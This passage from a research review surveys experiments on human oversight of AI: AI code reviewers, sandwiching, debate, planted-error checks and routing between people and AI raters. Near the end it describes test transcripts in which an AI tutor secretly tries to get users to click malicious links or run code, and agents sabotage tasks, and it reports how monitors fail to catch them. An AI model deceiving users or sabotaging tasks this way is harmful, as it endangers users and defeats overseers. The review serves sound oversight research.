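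For the remaining third of the reviews, Tufano and colleagues wrote an ideal review that named every planted issue, but told developers that an AI had written it. Developers kept nearly all of it but saved no time, apparently because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Each condition had 24 reviews, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from GPT-4's help. But the results are a reason to show people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own, as Tufano and colleagues suggest.

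*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two versions of an AI assistant at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. Developers generally preferred the version that presented its review at the start to the one that responded only when asked, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The trial compared what developers liked, and they could like a tool even if it narrowed their search for problems.

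### What developers do with AI comments

Later studies have tested much stronger critics on whole codebases, but most of these studies don't compare people alone, the critic alone and the two together, as OpenAI did. Many look at pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before they become part of the main code.

OpenAI's newer reviewer can search an entire codebase and run code. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Trębacz and colleagues report that it commented on 36% of the pull requests that the company's coding agent, Codex, had written without human help. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

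The reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues think the two response rates are similar enough to suggest that oversight has not weakened much. But when they tested the reviewer on code with problems that people had already confirmed, it consistently found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in Codex's. They also warn that teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee. They have seen fewer bug fixes after merging, but give no figures and no comparison with people working alone.

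Developers outside OpenAI seem to be more selective. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. This measure is stricter than OpenAI's, which counted any code change that followed a comment. Neither measure shows who was right, because a developer can ignore a valid warning or act on a mistaken one.

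Zhong and colleagues also found that people had 11.8% more rounds of discussion when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing human-written code. Conversations started by an AI got no reply in 85 to 87% of cases. In 94% of the 928 conversations in which an AI reviewed AI-written code, the agent was reviewing its own work.

### What people and newer critics each miss

The best recent figures on missed bugs come from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that someone later fixed. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the change was merged in half of the pull requests, and people found it only afterwards in the rest. Yang and colleagues then gave each pull request to AI reviewers without telling them it contained a bug.

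Claude Opus 5 was the best of them. Its five highest-ranked comments included the bug in 79.6% of cases where human reviewers had caught it and 64.2% of cases where they had missed it. Its overall rate was 71.9%, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in 2026.

Pooling the human and AI findings raises the total to 82.1%. This is all of the bugs that people caught plus 64.2% of those they missed, and nobody worked with the AI. The people-only score is 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. The pooled score also depends on whether a developer would recognise the right comment among the roughly six that Claude wrote per pull request. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, include bugs that nobody ever noticed, or separate AI-written code from the rest. It does show that a strong critic and human reviewers miss different bugs, which is the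 first requirement for a team.

People were better than the AI reviewers at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at spotting severe bugs and reliability problems. The AI reviewers had more trouble with bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. Yang and colleagues tested them on another 800 pull requests from two large company codebases, where such bugs were more common, and their performance fell by up to 25.5%. The visibility of the bugs accounted for about a fifth of that drop.

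*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a very small test which illustrates that an AI critic may miss bugs when it doesn't know the conventions the code should follow. Claude found all five planted textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years. Five other functions broke conventions that a reader could not infer from the code, such as how insurers divide an annual premium. The detection rate for these ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. A person who knows the business could supply the missing rule, either during the review or in a written specification beforehand.

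Human reviewers also raise many points that are not bugs. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 pull requests. ChatGPT-4 proposed about 2.4 times as many changes as the humans did, but raised only 10% of the quality issues they had raised. It is an older model than Claude Opus 5, which surely explains part of the contrast between their results. The tests also differed, since Yang and colleagues counted only bugs that someone had fixed, while comments about quality can be a matter of taste.

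Adding more AI reviewers also leaves many errors undetected. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote code and analysis and planted errors in them, and the reviewers included models from other companies. An automated check found that the pooled reviews identified only 56.7% of the planted errors.

People can also contribute before the AI reviews anything. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model drafts a scoring guide for each bug, an expert corrects it once, and an AI judge then uses it to assess every AI-written fix for that bug. On 115 fixes, the judge accepted 93% of the valid ones, and 94% of those it rejected were invalid. Its agreement with human raters was moderate overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and higher, at 0.75, on the fixes where the raters were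 unanimous. The right answers came from those same raters, so the test can't show whether the judge caught faults they had missed.

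## Experiments on whether people notice when an AI is wrong

Often there is no critic to point out flaws in an AI's answer, and the person reading it has to decide whether to believe it. If the answer is wrong, they may miss the error, notice it but leave it uncorrected, or try to check the answer and become surer of it as a result.

Two well-studied habits contribute to these failures. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Automation bias can lead to confirmation bias when someone assumes that the AI is right and then looks for reasons why.

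### Questioning an unreliable model

An early experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), gave encouraging results. To study scalable oversight before any AI surpassed people across the board, the researchers used a design called *sandwiching*, in which the model is better at a task than the participants but worse than experts. The participants must get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then compare those answers with the experts'.

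Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two tests. MMLU consists of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY consists of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. They could ask a chatbot anything, and for QuALITY the chatbot had the full text. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 alone.

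| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The human-AI teams did much better than either people alone or the model alone, a result called complementarity. Participants reported that they had learned to trust the chatbot on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option separately, wiping the chatbot's memory in between, to see whether its answers would contradict each other. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

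The scores come from only four people per test. Each test began with five, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each because the design requires people who know less than the model. Working alone, those two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, far above the other participants and also above the model. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn when to trust the model. They couldn't get this feedback on questions nobody knew the answers to.

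Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers into a weighted vote, the answers that reached the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

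Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations to see whether the questioning had produced the gains. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a second data set from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

A hard question can lead to both a longer conversation and a wrong answer, so the longer conversations did not necessarily cause the errors. But the pattern is what one would expect if people answered the questions they knew and mostly accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the others. Alone, they score 55%. A model is right 60% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't. If the person answers what they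 know and copies the model on the rest, they score 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76%. These invented figures are close to the real MMLU results, even though the person in the example never finds a mistake by examining the model's reasoning.

The gain comes entirely from questions that the person can answer and the model can't, and there are fewer of these as models learn more. If the model in the example improves to 95%, the same strategy gives 97%, a gain of two points instead of sixteen. Even this gain disappears if the person is wrong about one in twenty of the things they think they know. The strategy therefore helps least with the most capable models, which are the ones that most need scalable oversight.

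This explanation fits MMLU better than QuALITY. QuALITY participants had not read the stories, so they had little prior knowledge, but they could search the on-screen text for the passages the chatbot mentioned. Some of the QuALITY gain therefore probably came from checking the chatbot's claims against the text.

### When people don't know the answer

Recchia and colleagues wanted to see what people achieve by questioning an AI about a subject they don't already know, so they chose subjects that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 online participants answered one two-option question on each subject. The researchers had recorded GPT-3.5's answers beforehand and arranged for it to be right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants estimated how likely each option was,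 questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then revised their estimates. Their instructions included the techniques that participants in Bowman and colleagues' study had found useful.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, so the experiment found augmentation. It did not find complementarity, because GPT-3.5 was right 75% of the time when asked directly and people would have done better by copying its answer.

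Each of the 192 participants had one case in which GPT-3.5's recorded answer was wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 cases, GPT-3.5 happened to give the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced the right answer together from several replies. By this count, questioning worked in about a fifth of the 192 cases. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

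Before their conversation, half of the participants read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer. Considering the opposite view is an established way to reduce confirmation bias. Final accuracy was 73% in this group and 69% in the other, but the improvement in accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The arguments did seem to help when GPT-3.5's recorded answer was wrong, as participants who had read them were then right more often. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs replicating.

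Reading both arguments also made participants move less towards GPT-3.5's answer and their probability estimates less accurate on average. When an AI is right three times out of four, people who trust it will usually look well calibrated, even if they cannot tell which answers are wrong.

### Research that made people surer

The participants in that experiment could not look anything up. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks and asked them to spend about 20 minutes per question searching the web, without using AI. Before searching, everyone read an answer and an explanation by GPT-4, whose answers were right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to investigate. For a Lojban translation, these might include the exact meaning of each verb.

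People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, so neither group did better than someone who simply accepted GPT-4's answer. In the first wave of 67 participants, people with the list did slightly worse (72% against 74%). Specialists who reviewed the suggestions on it thought only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert, so a better list might have had a different effect.

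Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer. They also scored 73% on average, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answer, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have moved the scores of both strong and weak participants closer to the AI's own accuracy. However, the group was very small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

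After 20 minutes of research, participants in the main experiment had on average become more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The research had some value, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but ideally it would have lowered confidence in wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. GPT-4's explanation for one Lojban question began by translating a phrase that appeared in both options. A participant who looked up that phrase and found the translation correct would have learned nothing about which option was right, but might still have trusted the answer more. Some sources may also have been misleading or hard to understand, and the experiment can't separate the effect of poor sources from that of confirmation bias. One possible response is to show people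 the evidence an AI has found without its verdict, as some later experiments have done.

### Debate before a human judge

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that defending a false claim is harder than exposing one, so a judge who could not find a flaw alone may recognise it when the opposing AI points it out.

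Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer assigned by the researchers, which is wrong half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results, which were mixed. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when there was no such information gap, though their judges were AI models.

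Two newer experiments studied human judges who start out with a mistaken belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether claims were true, such as whether homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either copy.

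Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while hearing from a single consultant left it almost unchanged, at 61% before and 60% after. Much of the difference came from judges who started with the right answer. When a consultant argued for the wrong one, about half of these judges changed their minds. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 23% of sessions with a consultant and 9% of debates. Judges with sceptical views had a final accuracy of 69% after debate and 64% after hearing from a consultant, a difference that could be due to chance.

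Debate also strengthened mistaken beliefs less than consultancy did. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session, confidence rose by 10% after debate and 20% after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues tested debate with Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person judged one debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, but stayed roughly the same with consultancy (51% before and 49% after).

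This is a real improvement on a low starting point, but 58% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the rise could come from people who dropped a false belief without learning which answer was right. If every judge had guessed after the debate, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but the rise in accuracy on those questions, from 51% to 58%, was not statistically significant.

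Neither experiment provides strong evidence for using a person as the judge. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that followed the same kind of debate were right 70% of the time, the same as people, and AI judges told to imitate particular kinds of people reached 79%. In the study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before reading the debate and 90% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

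The comparison with consultancy also makes debate look better than it should, because a consultant that argues for the wrong side half the time is a much worse guide than a real assistant, which normally gives the answer it rates as most likely. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a person who always believes it will also be right 90% of the time, so debate would have to do better than that. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which any oversight method had done so with human judges and a modern model. The experiment by Carro and colleagues did not test this either, because it too assigned the consultant a side. Experiments so far have shown that debate can protect people against an AI that argues for a falsehood, but not that it helps them more than an honest answer from the same AI.

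### How many planted errors people catch

In most of these experiments, researchers infer from a person's final answer whether they noticed an error. Researchers who plant an error can measure this more directly by asking people what they think of the output that contains it.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people notice wrong scores from an AI judge that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and explanations, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores up or down by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that some scores had been altered.

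The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers kept for analysis. They also wrongly disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, which were the largest. They were somewhat better at spotting undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

The share of a reviewer's objections that are unfounded depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 10 of 100 scores were wrong, a reviewer who matched the experts' rates would catch four or five of the mistakes and object to nine correct scores, so about two-thirds of the objections would be unfounded. That share would be higher with a more accurate AI.

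The AI also caught things the experts had missed. It flagged that one biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. On scores without planted errors, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. Some of this improvement may come from scoring the videos a second time, and a single researcher had set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. The improvement was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points, when measured against references based only on the experts' unaided scores.

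A much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), shows that the share of errors people catch depends strongly on the kind of error. It tests how people check AI output in general, with no real AI system under scrutiny. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to verify greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make on this task. Each worker saw the relevant table next to the figure and could mark the figure as correct or incorrect.

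Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that could not be recognised without applying the reporting rules, although those rules were on every screen. Only 21% of workers correctly handled one figure that was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know how companies account for purchased electricity. If AI systems make fewer slips and more mistakes of understanding as they improve, the remaining errors will be the kind that these workers mostly missed.

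### Seeing an error and letting it stand

People sometimes have everything they need to see that an AI is wrong and still don't fully correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four right answers, which made the suggestion too harsh (the fair grade was 8), and others saw only one, which made it too lenient (the fair grade was 2). The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that an AI had. No AI was involved, so this experiment, too, concerns the checking of AI output in general.

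When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22% of the error that remained when they thought a colleague had suggested the grade. When the suggestion was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

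The effect of the AI label was small compared with the error that remained under both labels. A teacher who left the suggested grade unchanged would have been three points from the fair grade. The answers were already marked, so working out the fair grade took only simple arithmetic, yet teachers were still 1.4 to 1.9 points away on average. The suggested grade itself probably influenced them strongly, whoever had supposedly given it. The experiment can't show how strongly, because no group graded the exercise without a suggestion. Teachers also weren't asked whether they had noticed the error, so some may have missed it and others may have noticed it but corrected only part of it.

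Goulas and colleagues think that teachers let harsh AI grades stand because harshness made the AI seem competent. Their evidence is weak because teachers were asked about competence after they had graded, and they rated the human grader as more competent than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient case.

The experts in *EduPanel* also seldom changed their scores. They revised 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without changing their own. In this design, that is usually the right response, because the experts scored the video before they saw the AI's score and had no reason to change a sound score after rejecting a wrong one. Their reluctance did more harm when the AI was right and they were wrong, as with the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data, who also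 gave their own answer first.

The teachers, by contrast, saw the suggested grade before giving their own. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest a trade-off. People who judge first can fall back on their own answer when the AI is wrong, but may also stick to it when the AI is right. People who see the AI's answer first tend to end up close to it.

Effort can also discourage people from acting on an error. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. These workers made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the others. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. It was 68% against 66% in the raw data, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for age, attitudes and other characteristics. Having to find the right figure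 may have shown some workers that the AI's was correct.

Making it a lot of work to report a fault would be a bad idea in a safety audit, even if overall accuracy stayed the same, because a missed fault is usually worse than a false alarm.

### Which remedies worked

Paying people for accuracy had little effect. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, half of the participants knew that they could earn £6 if their way of questioning the model helped another AI to answer similar questions, but they did no better than the rest. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of workers, which also had no meaningful effect. Recchia and colleagues offered the strongest incentive in the second wave of their web research experiment, where they paid $15 for each correct answer. In that wave, people still became surer of GPT-4's wrong answers, but the list of suggestions no longer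 made them do worse, though the researchers had also changed the instructions.

Money can only help people who would find the error if they tried harder, and many of these participants probably lacked the necessary knowledge. The results suggest that a reason to be careful is not enough when reviewers don't understand the subject, which is compatible with Cachon's argument that reviewers need such a reason.

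Encountering the AI's mistakes early didn't make people more careful either. The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half of Beck and colleagues' workers and all right for the other half. Both groups did equally well on the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change anyone's opinion of AI, particularly as the workers did not learn which of their answers had been right.

People's existing attitudes mattered more. Just under half of the workers had answered a survey about AI a week before the task. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. In the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, the AI label clearly affected teachers who were confident with technology. It had no detectable effect on those who were not, though the difference between the groups is uncertain. Both findings compare different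 kinds of people, so they don't show that making someone more sceptical would make them a better checker. But they are a reason not to staff a review team only with people who are enthusiastic about AI, as the staff of an AI company may well be. Beck and colleagues recommend a varied group of reviewers. They also suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging an error doesn't create extra work for the person who flags it. They didn't test either idea.

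Showing people the case for both answers has the best support of the remedies tested. It helped in both of the recent debate experiments, and in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment it seemed to help when the AI was wrong. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several human judges by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it, the highest that people reached in their study. The same method did not significantly improve the accuracy of groups of AI judges, even with more judges.

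## Experiments that divide checking between people and AI

When people see an AI's answer, they often can't tell whether to trust it. Routing, which divides the checking between people and AI, takes that decision away from them. Routing improved fact-checking in Jain and colleagues' study, but there was almost no gain in a later experiment with a wider range of tasks.

### Fact-checking Gemini's answers

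Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict counted as correct. If all three missed an error that the AI found, the AI's verdict counted as wrong.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence on each, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. A sentence passed only if every claim in it did. To check that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, for example, the rater might look up how much they contain and how much an adult needs.

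The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and about 33 of those runs followed the required format. Its confidence was the share of these runs that gave the same verdict. If the AI judged a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 runs, its confidence was 61%, below the 62% threshold, so the sentence went to people. With 21 matching runs, the AI's verdict would have stood.

The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences, and a majority vote of online raters on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the raters, which is still below the AI.) The routed team was right on 89.3%. The threshold sent 280 sentences to people, or 14.6% of the total. On those, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%, so routing gained

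0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

or about 30 more correct verdicts. The gain is small, but it requires people to check fewer than one sentence in six.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which may have made routing look slightly better than it is. When they later collected new human ratings and kept the threshold at 62%, the human-AI team scored 90.3%. This result is somewhat reassuring, although the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same as before.

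### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Nine groups of raters each saw a different selection of the AI's output, and a tenth group worked without it. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody belonged to more than one. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 routed sentences. The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row.

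| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Only the combination of search results and quotations produced a statistically significant improvement. It helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but led to heavy over-reliance when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance. Search results without the selected quotations made little difference (68.7%), so the AI's choice of quotations seems to have mattered.

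One group of raters saw two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate. They scored 64.9%, no better than people working alone. The AI had not been trained to argue both sides, and its two arguments were by far the longest form of help, so raters may have ignored them.

Evidence alone worked best partly because the router sent people sentences on which the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, so its verdicts were poor advice. If the accuracy rates in the table held for other sentences, showing the verdict would work better once the AI was right about three-quarters of the time. But a good router would leave most of those sentences to the AI. Help that works well on a whole dataset can therefore fail on the part that people check.

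Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw only the search results and quotations. A majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5% of the routed sentences, which raised the whole team's accuracy to 91.3%. Even with evidence, people who checked every sentence did not outperform the AI, so the team also needed routing. Every form of help made raters slower, and reading evidence added more time than most.

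### What changed as raters gained practice

By the last round of the study, many raters had practised the task, and individual raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the routed sentences they scored 74.1%, slightly more than less practised raters had scored with the evidence.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The routed team scored 90.5% with it and 90.3% without it. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence score, now lowered their accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

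Practised raters have probably learned to find good sources, so the AI's quotations help them less. They also lose more correct answers by following the AI's verdicts. If the AI is right 60% of the time, deferring to it lowers the accuracy of a rater who is right 74% of the time more than that of a rater who is right 67% of the time. Jain and colleagues did not test these explanations directly, but they warn that assistance that works for one group of raters may not work for another, or for the same group later.

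Practice may also account for some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the later round was open to everyone who had taken part before. Better evidence for showing quotations alone comes from the second round, where quotations raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% in a comparison between separate groups.

A bonus for accuracy did not stop raters from relying too much on the AI. In a related experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

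### A test on nine kinds of material

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these results extend beyond fact-checking. Rishub Jain led both studies, so the second is not an independent check of the first. The second study's 1,886 items came from nine sources and included graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles, factual searches and questions about long stories. Three sources consisted of transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving a user or secretly sabotaging a task.

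GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers averaged its confidence over the runs that gave the most common answer. They used 40% of the items to adjust these averages to the model's real accuracy and to choose routing thresholds. They tested the team on the remaining items, which avoided the problem with Jain and colleagues' threshold. They left one source out of the routing test because the model had answered 98.3% of that source's items correctly.

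The human answers came from 420 online raters with experience evaluating AI. They could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely only on AI. The people-only score may therefore reflect some help from AI.

On the 952 test items, a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9% and the best routed team 69.3%. The team's gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI is about four items, far too few to rule out chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

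People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have raised the score only to about 78%. The actual routing rules achieved very little of that gain. They left 93 to 99% of items with the AI, because its confidence was often similar whether it was right or wrong.

### Confidence fails on deception

The AI's confidence was least useful on the deception transcripts, the items closest to real scrutiny of an AI system. Comparing a transcript the model judged correctly with one it judged incorrectly, we would find it more confident about the one it judged correctly only about half the time, which is no better than chance. In a sample of items from across the benchmark, the figure was about 80%. Adjusting the confidence scores for the deception transcripts cannot fix this, because they contain no information about which verdicts are right.

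In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor secretly tried to make users click a suspicious link, run code or find a researcher's email address. People scored 83.3% on the test items from this set and the AI checker scored 81.7%, but their errors differed in a way that looked promising for a team. People caught attempts at social manipulation that the AI missed, and the AI caught technical threats that people missed. Xu and colleagues suggest routing items by type of threat instead of by confidence, but they found the pattern by reading the results afterwards and have not tested such a rule.

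In the sabotage set, either the AI or the people, but not both, were right on 60% of the transcripts, so a good router could have improved accuracy a great deal. But neither did well alone, with the AI right on 58% of the test transcripts and people on 42%. Sabotage succeeded in 71 of the 106 transcripts in the full set, so someone who called every transcript suspicious would have been right about 67% of the time. The labels may also have penalised careful raters. A transcript counted as innocent if the agent had not completed its harmful task, so a rater who flagged a failed attempt could have been marked wrong.

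### Two answers, or many small questions

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the items on which the AI was least confident. These tests used 122 items, with 46 people receiving the first kind of help and 59 the second.

In *two-answer assistance*, people saw the model's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. People improved from 43.5% to 60.9% when the AI's main answer was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. People tended to settle on the first suggestion, even in some cases where the second was right.

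Xu and colleagues describe this pattern as over-reliance, because people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. It would not count as over-reliance by Jain and colleagues' measure, because people with the suggestions did no worse on those items than people without them. Many of the people who adopted a wrong suggestion would have been wrong anyway. It is safer to conclude that the suggestions passed on the AI's knowledge but didn't help people much to find its mistakes. The suggestions also did little to increase what a perfect router could achieve, which with majority votes was 53.3% without them and 51.6% with them.

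In *subtask delegation*, the model split each question into smaller ones, nearly nine on average, and answered them. If it was less than 80% confident in one of these answers, a person had to supply their own, which happened for about a fifth of the smaller questions. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

This worked best on multi-step factual searches, such as identifying a politician from two separate clues. Accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI. On questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but this only matched the AI's accuracy, and the AI had answered almost all of the smaller questions. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3%. Each percentage is based on only 12 to 20 items.

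On the 17 deception transcripts, the method got every answer wrong. In one, a tutor tried to make a user click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the case into ten questions on topics such as weeds and ground-cover plants. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people who filled in the missing answers had no chance to judge its behaviour. Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write questions about the assistant's conduct, or letting people read the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

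### Why one team gained more than the other

Both studies sent people the items the AI was least confident about, but the kinds of items were very different. The table gives people's majority-vote scores.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People, low-confidence items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| AI, low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
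| Routed team, all items | 89.3% | 69.3% |

In the DeepMind study, people did better than the AI on low-confidence sentences. In the wider study, low-confidence questions were mostly hard for everyone, so handing all of them over to people would have lowered the score.

The tasks explain part of this difference. Someone with no special training can often check a sentence by finding a good source, but a web search is unlikely to be enough for a hard question about organic chemistry. The AI raters also differed. Jain and colleagues had trained theirs for a single task, and its confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well. GPT-5-mini was a newer general-purpose model, and it outscored people by 19 points, compared with 7 in the DeepMind study. The studies differed in all these ways at once, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

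Neither study tested domain experts. Experts might have added much more on the science questions, where the online raters lacked the necessary knowledge. Today's best models are well ahead of both AI raters and may leave fewer errors for people to correct.

### Independent tests of routing and evidence

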